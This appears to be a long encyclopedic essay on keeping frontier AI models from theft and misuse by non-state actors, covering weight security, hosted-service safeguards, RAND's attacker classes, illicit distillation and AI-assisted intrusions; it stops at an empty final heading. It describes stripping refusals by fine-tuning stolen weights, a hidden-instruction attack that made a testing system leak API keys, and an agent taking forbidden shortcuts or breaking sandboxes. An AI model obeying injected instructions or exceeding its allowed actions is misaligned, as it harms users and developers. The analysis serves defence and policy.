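# Preventing the theft and misuse of frontier AI models by non-state actors

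## Frontier models, their weights and why access to them matters

Keeping criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from stealing or misusing frontier AI models is a problem in both computer security and public policy. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that build the leading ones mostly keep them on computers they control and sell access over the internet. A malicious outsider can try to steal the model, take over a paying customer's account, copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers, or sign up as a customer and misuse it without being noticed. Outsiders don't need any of these methods to get some capable models, because the developers have put them online for anyone to download.

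How much control the developer keeps in each of these cases depends mostly on where one very large file of numbers sits.

### The model as a file of numbers

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, writing code or operating other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. Under either definition, the set of frontier models changes as new ones are developed, so a list of models worth guarding is out of date within months.

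Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections from one layer to the next. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the next attempt comes closer. Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages. Pre-training gives the network its broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the result with much less computation, using chosen examples and a system of rewards and penalties. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so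 anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The computer breaks the user's text into tokens (about four for every three English words), passes them through the model's layers and produces the answer.

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Those figures are from 2024, and the models are long out of date. Anthropic now charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A 750-word reply therefore costs a customer about four cents.

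Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is the layout of the network before training sets the weights. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to protect than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

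### A request to a hosted service

Developers give outsiders different degrees of access to their models. Some models can't be used by anyone outside the company. Others are available through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it a little further for their own purposes, without handing over the weights. All of these are closed models, because the developer keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, most of their developers keep back the training code and data.

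A closed model that customers use over the internet is a hosted service. Suppose a programmer at a small firm wants to use one to check the firm's code for security flaws.

The firm first opens an account, which gives the developer a name, an email address and a means of payment. The developer can refuse the customer, ask for proof of identity or set a spending limit. It then issues the firm an API key, a long secret string that the firm's software attaches to every request. The service checks the key before processing a request, and at this point the developer can count requests, slow them down or cancel the key. The key proves only possession, so if someone copies it, the service treats that person's requests as the firm's.

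Next the request goes through filters, which are usually classifiers, separate programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden. On Fable 5.2 they block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (a rehearsed attack on a system) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), along with most biology research tasks. The customer still gets an answer. An older model, Opus 4.8, handles blocked security requests and Opus 5 handles blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The programmer in the example may get the weaker model despite having done nothing wrong. Anthropic has been trying to make that rarer, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor.

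If the request passes, the model processes it, but its training may still lead it to refuse. The developer can monitor the model's internal computations and written reasoning while it works, and can filter the answer before sending it. When the model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the same checks can run at every step.

Developers can also use stored logs to find abuse that no filter could catch in a single message, such as a harmful project split into dozens of innocent-looking questions. They can then ban the account and look for others that behave the same way. Customers with confidential information dislike having their traffic stored. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, overriding contracts that had promised no retention, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*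 reported. By September it was offering businesses protections that it called equivalent to zero retention, while continuing to police malicious use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model from everyone at once. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* carries an old notice that access to Fable 5 "has been restored", which implies that the company can also switch the model off.

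### What the developer loses with the weights

Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos, which has looser safeguards on security and biology work, is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Because both are the same underlying model, the software around the weights and Anthropic's list of approved users keep the public from getting the same access as a vetted security team.

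A thief who copies those weights gets none of that software. The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers, and nobody can make the thief run them. The thief's requests never reach the developer, so it has no logs to search and no account to ban. If the developer later fixes a dangerous weakness, the fix does not reach the stolen copy.

A stolen copy of a model still has the refusals it was trained to give, but they provide little protection. Bengio and colleagues report that people can undo safety training by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, and that this is much easier with access to the weights than through a hosted service. Attackers can also take their time searching an open-weight model for weaknesses, then try what they find on similar closed models, whose developers would have noticed a direct search. Stolen weights would presumably work just as well for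 this.

Once a model's weights are out, whether through theft or deliberate publication, the developer cannot regain control of them. Websites that host models can delete copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find the file elsewhere or already have it. Theft and publication differ mainly in which models they expose. A company that publishes weights can test the model first and decide whether the risk is acceptable, while a thief would go for the company's most capable model, even if the company had judged it too dangerous to release.

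A terabyte-sized model is of little use to a lone hacker with a home computer, and RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens probably assumes a well-run data centre with the right chips. A gang with money could rent the hardware. The company renting it out could then notice misuse, though it would have much less information than the model's developer had.

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if "theft" means a break-in and excludes leaks by people who already had a copy. Neither statement covers thefts that nobody has detected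 or disclosed.

### Security and robustness

Keeping people out of a system is a separate job from making it behave well for the people who use it. The first is called security, which Bengio and colleagues define as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks. They call the second robustness, meaning safe behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make the system act harmfully.

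Breaking into a company's network and copying the weights is a failure of security. A jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, is a failure of robustness, and a paying customer can find one without breaching security. A stolen API key is harder to classify because the theft is a security failure, often the customer's rather than the developer's, but once the thief has access, only the robustness of the service can prevent harm.

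Securing model weights cannot replace safeguards against misuse by customers, or vice versa. Even perfect data-centre security does not stop a fraudster from misusing a model through a subscription, and someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without even the best classifiers the developer has built. RAND's report covers only the theft of weights and explicitly excludes misuse through legitimate APIs.

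A company can check whether it has secured every copy of a file, but robustness is harder to establish because testers cannot try every possible input. TechCentral.ie reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across forbidden requests in general. That is a good result, but it provides little evidence about narrower jailbreaks that work on a single kind of request. Some months earlier, Bengio and colleagues found that developers across the industry had made progress but that attackers still got past safeguards at a high rate.

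### From weights to Mythos

Most concern about stolen models was commercial until about 2023, when RAND published an interim report on securing weights. Sella Nevo, who led the work, thought it "eminently plausible" that within two years AI models would be significantly important to national security (VentureBeat, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). The full report, published on 30 May 2024, drew on interviews with 32 experts. In its announcement, RAND (2024) counted 38 distinct ways to attack a developer to get its weights. The report also proposed five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

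Nevo's forecast was about right. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It expected others to reach the same capabilities before long, perhaps including some with no commitment to using them safely.

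Governments reacted within weeks. Officials warned that criminal or terrorist groups could use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system, AsiaOne reported, and the US Treasury worked with the eleven largest banks to patch their software. On 14 May, during a summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Getting hold of a model could mean stealing its weights or opening an account, and practices that help against one may do nothing about the other. By 21 September there was also a proposal for an alert system through which the two countries could flag AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi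 talks*).

The restriction was brief. On 9 June, barely two months after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards attached. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how abrupt the change was. The head start had still been useful. By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations.

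Frontier models have kept getting more capable. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 publicly known software flaws, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Finding new flaws matters more to an attacker, and the evidence on that comes from users. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of Mozilla's code. Fable 5.2, the public version, also sustained a large project, coordinating more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system.

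The evidence is more mixed in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's own assessment, in which teams of specialists used the model on demanding research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk.

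## What co-option means and who counts as a non-state actor

A criminal who wants the abilities of a frontier model can co-opt an existing one instead of training their own. Co-option means using someone else's model for one's own harmful purposes, through theft, unauthorised access, copying or abuse of permitted access. Misuse is broader and covers any harmful use, including a company's harmful use of a model it built.

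### Five routes to someone else's model

An actor gains the most by stealing the weights, because none of the developer's controls apply to a stolen copy. The developer's only real chance to stop misuse of the weights is to prevent the theft.

With stolen access, the actor uses a customer's account or API key, and the model stays on the developer's servers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a thief can resell AI credentials, use computing power that someone else pays for, and hide activity under the owner's name. In the report's cases, the thieves took keys from customers and never broke into Anthropic's own systems. A developer can cancel a key once it notices the theft, but it depends on customers to keep their keys secret.

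An actor can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to distill another developer's model without permission. The copier gets a separate model with some of the original's abilities but without its safeguards. The developer can block the accounts that collect the outputs, but it can't control the finished copy. The policy site Just Security warns that if the copier publishes the weights, powerful capabilities could reach state or non-state actors who want them for cyberattacks.

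A paying customer who breaks the terms of service gets the least control over the model, because the safeguards still apply to every request and the developer can close the account.

Calling the harmful use of public weights "co-option" stretches the word a little, because the developer let anyone download them. But the actor is still turning another organisation's work to harmful ends, and this is the easiest route. RAND (2024) noted that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

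| Route | What the actor gains | What the developer still controls | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model, to run and retrain at will | Nothing on the stolen copy | Security around the weights |
| Stolen access | The hosted model, at the owner's expense and under the owner's name | The model, its filters and logs, and the key | Protecting keys and accounts; spotting unusual use |
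| Copying through outputs | A separate model with some of the original's abilities | The original and the accounts that query it, but not the copy | Detecting bulk collection; revealing less of the model's reasoning |
| Abuse by a paying customer | Whatever the safeguards let through | Everything, including who may be a customer | Safeguards, vetting and bans |
| Public weights | A complete model, but only one that the developer chose to publish | Nothing after release | Testing before release, and sometimes not publishing |

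One campaign can combine several routes. The copiers that Anthropic caught used stolen API keys as well as thousands of fake accounts, some opened with stolen cards. Better protection of keys would therefore also slow copying.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose someone finds a working API key in public code and uses it to ask a few idle questions of a model reserved for vetted organisations. Because they had no harmful purpose, this is unauthorised access rather than co-option. But the developer can't know their purpose at the time, and either way it has lost control over who uses the model.

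Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, faced a similar problem when they scored accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The traditional formula multiplies threat by vulnerability by impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. They instead added the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact, so a case with no clear intent still scored above zero. Their example is a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. A developer has much the same reason to treat the idle visitor as a breach.

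An employee who publishes the weights out of a belief that AI should be open is harder to classify, because the employee had permission to handle the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the methods behind AI models (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats an insider who passes secrets to someone with no right to them as acting without authorisation, whatever the insider's own credentials. By that standard the leak is theft. It isn't yet co-option, because the leaker has not used the model for harm, but anyone who downloads the weights could.

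Neither company had closely guarded its model in the two leaks that RAND counted. RAND's Sella Nevo described both in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Meta had been giving its Llama model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer and jokingly suggested that the uploader might credit the company. Nevo did not consider either leak the kind of event that worried RAND.

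A criminal who steals access to a model and sells it to a government is a non-state actor, and the buyer is a state actor. Both have co-opted the model. This case matters for defence because the thief's own abilities don't limit the damage. A gang that doesn't know how to use stolen weights might still know who would buy them.

A model can also break into systems with no outsider directing it, for instance when an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in a task that its own developer set. This is a failure of training or containment rather than co-option, because nobody has turned the model to their own ends, and account bans would not have prevented it. It becomes co-option when the model follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it reads. Anthropic describes a criminal who used hidden instructions to get an AI vendor's automated testing system to release the API keys it held,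 which is closest to stolen access.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Attackers differ in money, people, skill, time and the access they start with. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) combines these differences into one scale with five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

| Class | Staffing | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
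| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
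| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

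The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation, and the same group can appear in more than one class. A skilled gang that attacks thousands of websites at random is running an OC1 operation. The most capable states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so an attacker can fall between two of them.

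Attackers in classes OC1 to OC3 are usually non-state actors, while those in OC4 and OC5 are usually state actors, since only a government can offer legal cover or tap a country's communications network. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that attackers in the lower classes mostly attack for money or for fun.

RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates, though the two have little in common, because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. The protective measures only partly overlap, since a researcher who decides to steal a model may know little about hacking but is already past the outer defences. Nevo also used a calculation to show why access lists should be short. If 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50).

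### When the line between state and non-state blurs

Individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations are clearly non-state actors, and Kyle Chan counts them as such in the essay that opens Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which deals with weapons of mass destruction, legally defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The word "lawful" makes this definition hard to apply when an intelligence service hires a gang off the books. The gang is working for a state but arguably has no lawful authority from it, so it might count as non-state. For AI security, it is simpler to ask whether the person is acting for a government. By that test, the gang is a state actor while it does the job and a non-state actor when it goes back to robbing people for its own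 gain.

This happens with government hackers too. Security researchers at Cisco Talos think some state-sponsored hackers probably ran operations for personal profit alongside their espionage, and some criminals probably collected information they could sell to spies. According to the security company Recorded Future (2026), the growing overlap between states, criminals and private technology firms makes it easier for governments to deny involvement.

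Some of Anthropic's cases are hard to classify as state or non-state. One group in Hunan, China, scanned foreign government networks and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. At least two of its members were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not name an agency behind it. In another case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and changed its political line to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic found no evidence that a government had directed it and could not identify the customers. If one was a government, the agency was a state proxy part of the time, possibly without knowing it.

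The AI companies that copy American models raise the same question. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026), the White House blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for industrial-scale distillation. That phrase could describe a private firm or a government laboratory. A company that copies a model to compete with it is a non-state actor unless its government directed the work, but it poses a very different problem from a ransomware gang. The two problems become connected if the company publishes its copy and the gang downloads it.

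### Whether defences built for criminals are enough

A developer worried only about non-state actors could argue that gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees all belong to OC3 or below. Defences that stop OC3 attackers should then stop all of them, and the developer could skip the much more expensive measures needed against an intelligence service.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* gives some support for treating non-state actors as less capable than states. RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with basic security. The report's summary puts about a dozen methods out of reach for non-state actors, while a later chapter lists eight. In the published scores, at least nine methods have the minimum rating for OC3, the class that includes cybercrime syndicates.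 Although these counts differ, each shows a real gap between criminal gangs and states.

But the argument assumes that a gang with ten skilled people can do only ten people's work. RAND's definitions date from before AI agents could carry out much of an attack, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026.

By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it. A hacktivist, a criminal crew and a spy linked to the Russian state had all run campaigns against many victims that would previously have required teams of skilled operators. The hacktivist, working alone with stolen API keys, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic said that intent was now the main difference between state and criminal attackers.

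Guru and colleagues examine a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of an account's risk score and accounted for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

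This is good evidence that skill matters less than it used to, but weaker evidence that gangs have become equal to states. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable, and the researchers selected the 832 accounts because they had enough detail about each one. The score measures how worrying an account looks and was not designed to predict whether an attack will succeed. Most of the accounts used AI for preparation, such as writing malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, a step that often determines whether a difficult intrusion succeeds.

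Attacking more victims is different from attacking harder ones. RAND's classes describe what one operation can do to one target. Anthropic's attackers used methods that defenders already knew, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. A gang that robs forty poorly defended companies at once has become more productive, but it has not shown that it could get into a well-defended one. The criminal who tricked the AI vendor's testing system went on to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, and also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This is the closest thing to a direct test, but it is only one case, reported by the company that held off the attack.

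Whether AI moves gangs up a class depends on which of a state's advantages it can replace. It can plausibly replace a large staff looking for zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker. In 2024 RAND's experts scored OC3 at 4 for finding and exploiting a single zero-day but at only 2 for having them at scale, where OC4 scored 4. Governments can also get zero-days in bulk by other means. Nevo pointed to Chinese rules that require researchers to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. The Hunan group, by contrast, ran AI agents continuously on network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. It used models weaker than Mythos; Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models during the period.

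Other advantages depend little on labour. Getting a spy hired by the target and getting past physical access controls each scored 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4. An AI model can write a convincing job application for the spy, but it can't protect the spy from arrest.

Cheap labour also helps gangs that stay in OC3, because they can make more attempts. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report, scores single operations but notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If one operation has a 5% chance of success, ten independent operations have a 40% chance of at least one success, and thirty have a 79% chance. These figures are too high for real attempts on the same target, which aren't independent because one good defence may stop them all. Still, RAND's standard of a defence that "likely" stops an OC3 attack becomes less reassuring as attacks get cheaper.

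A disloyal employee may gain more from a capable model than a criminal gang would. RAND assumed that such an employee would have plenty of access but little hacking skill. A capable model could supply that skill. None of Anthropic's published cases shows this happening at an AI developer, so it remains a guess, though a fairly natural one.

AI has probably moved some gangs part of the way from OC3 to OC4, helping them more with finding software flaws than with anything that needs a government's protection. A developer concerned only with non-state actors can still leave out defences against a military takeover of its data centre, but it should no longer assume that only governments have large stocks of zero-days.

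## Using AI models to break into networks and disrupt infrastructure

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with a model than with the other tools available. Anthropic judges it by speed, scale and depth. Roughly, speed is how quickly an attacker gets from the first step to the damage, scale is how many victims they can handle at once, and depth is how far they get into each one.

The comparison with other tools matters because a lot of hacking is easy. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was on the internet and still had its factory password. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, cites an official count of at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. Repeating the attack today with a chatbot's advice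 would count as an AI-assisted attack on a water system, but the uplift would be about zero because entering a factory password doesn't require an AI model. If the chatbot helped the same person reach hundreds of such controllers in one night, the uplift in scale would be large, even though each break-in would be just as simple.

The "other tools" against which uplift is measured include other models. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model adds little to what a free one offers, even if the free one greatly increased what attackers could do. Investigators also can't observe the same attack both with and without a model, so most claims about uplift in real attacks rest on an expert's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand.

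### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker looks for exposed systems and people with access to them. The attacker then prepares tools and gets in, often with a stolen password. Once inside, the attacker works out what the network contains, gains the privileges of more powerful accounts and moves from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. Finally, the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying data, encrypting machines for ransom or interfering with equipment.

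Models now help at each of these stages, with very different amounts of human supervision. Some of the attackers Anthropic caught used Claude for advice and to write code on request. Others let it run commands on a victim's network while a person picked each target, and a few left groups of agents attacking several victims for hours or days. Even then, people mostly chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it.

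A ransomware attack on a group of UK schools in September 2026 seems to fall in the middle of this range. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang encrypted 37 machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* describes how the security company Bitdefender inferred that a model had taken part, based on timing, which is indirect evidence. When a command failed, the next version typically arrived within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole thing. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which suggested that a person was choosing the steps and a model was handling the retries.

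Google found a more autonomous system on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the system ran around the clock, used published security updates to work out which flaws they fixed, and attacked websites that had not installed the updates, all without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google has not said who ran the system, but described it as the first it had seen attackers use to both find and exploit flaws with no human involved.

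The title of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) goes somewhat further than that finding. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished what it had observed from an attack that is autonomous at every stage. Still, the company's view has changed quickly. In March 2026 Mandiant, its incident-response unit, wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

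### What 832 banned accounts show

The study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues is a better guide to what attackers usually do with models than individual cases are. Automated systems and human investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers kept those with enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

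| What the account used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help building and hiding tools. They used the models inside victims' networks less often, but this use was growing. Between the first and second halves of the year, identifying accounts on a compromised network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts are small. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose much more, but the researchers assigned those risk levels using their own scoring system.

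Accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, because it counts actual or possible impact, and someone moving around inside a network has already compromised a victim.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques is a poor measure of danger, so this small gap doesn't show that beginners have nearly caught up. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that received the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, and several accounts that the researchers considered low risk used even more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around the model that let it carry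 out one stage after another with little human input.

The sample omits attackers whom Anthropic never noticed, who are probably the more careful ones. The requirement for detail also favours people who used Claude heavily over those who asked a few innocent-looking questions and did the rest elsewhere. An attacker who prepared with Claude and then switched to another company's model would be recorded only as preparing, so the low figure for lateral movement may partly reflect what Anthropic could see. The study also has no comparison group of attackers who didn't use AI. The 67.3% is a share of selected banned accounts and can't be used to infer what fraction of the world's malicious software comes from AI models.

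Surveys of victims have a different problem, which is that victims usually can't see what software the attacker was running, though they may notice a well-written phishing email or a fast attack. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis, in which 84% of ransomware victims reported that the attackers had used AI. The data on the 832 accounts has gaps, but it comes from a company that could read the requests.

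### ShinyHunters and the speed of data theft

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic caught several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude, each with its own tools. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials. One operator collected these by searching 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that their developers had left inside.

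The break-ins were fast. One affiliate stole a business software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another case, an attacker used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The attacks also spread from one victim to many. An affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then gathered login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attacker reached the data of thousands of organisations through a single supplier. The thieves took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

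Anthropic found that operators often didn't understand the systems they were in. They gave the model a goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to make sense of the network.

These cases are strong evidence that criminals can now work very fast with a model, but weaker evidence of how much the model added. ShinyHunters was already carrying out huge thefts, and Anthropic gives no timings for the same people working without Claude. People also directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's report. A person with a good stolen password can still do enormous damage without a model, though to fewer victims at a time.

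### An unknown flaw in criminal hands

A zero-day exploit is more valuable than stolen passwords because owners can change their passwords but have no fix to install for the flaw it uses. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit they had probably developed with AI, the first such case Google had identified. Several well-known criminal actors were planning to use it together against many victims.

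The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. It let an attacker who had a valid password get past the second login check, known as two-factor authentication. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an attack, but did not think the model was its own Gemini. The attack code was full of tutorial-style explanations, had a textbook layout and included a severity rating that the model had apparently made up.

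That is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the program. Google's case for AI discovery also relies on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the two-factor check. Conventional scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they look mainly for crashes and mishandled input, while language models are fairly good at noticing them. Good human reviewers notice them too, so the type of flaw makes AI discovery likely but not certain.

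The plan seems to have failed. Google told the maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a fix. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the plan.

Zero-days have become more common since then. Figures from Google's November report, cited in OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, show an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. The count doesn't separate flaws attackers found with AI from the rest, and a single exceptional month doesn't establish a trend.

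### From a utility's records to its pumps

A water or power company typically has an office network for email, bills and customer records, and an operational technology network that monitors and controls physical equipment. The second network often controls equipment through programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps.

An attacker can steal customer records without leaving the office network, but to reach the controls they must find a connection to the control network or a controller exposed to the internet. Causing an outage is harder still, because the attacker must know which changes would cause one and staff may be able to take over by hand. At Aliquippa, the operators disconnected the controller and ran the station manually. In 2020, ransomware spread from a gas company's office network into its control network and encrypted the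 screens that operators watch, but according to Hammer it did not affect the controllers.

Hospitals and banks are more exposed in one respect, because much of their work is handling records. A criminal can interrupt their services by encrypting ordinary office computers, without knowing anything about industrial equipment.

A model could help an attacker cross from one network to the other by supplying knowledge of specialised equipment. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes a test of ten models by Frenos, which sells security testing to infrastructure companies. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, and the best open-weight model did so in 36.2%. But the testers supplied the information about each target, and the models sometimes left out essential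 steps or assumed access they didn't have. Frenos acknowledged that it had not shown a model choosing and attacking a target by itself.

### Attacks on water, power, transport, hospitals and banks

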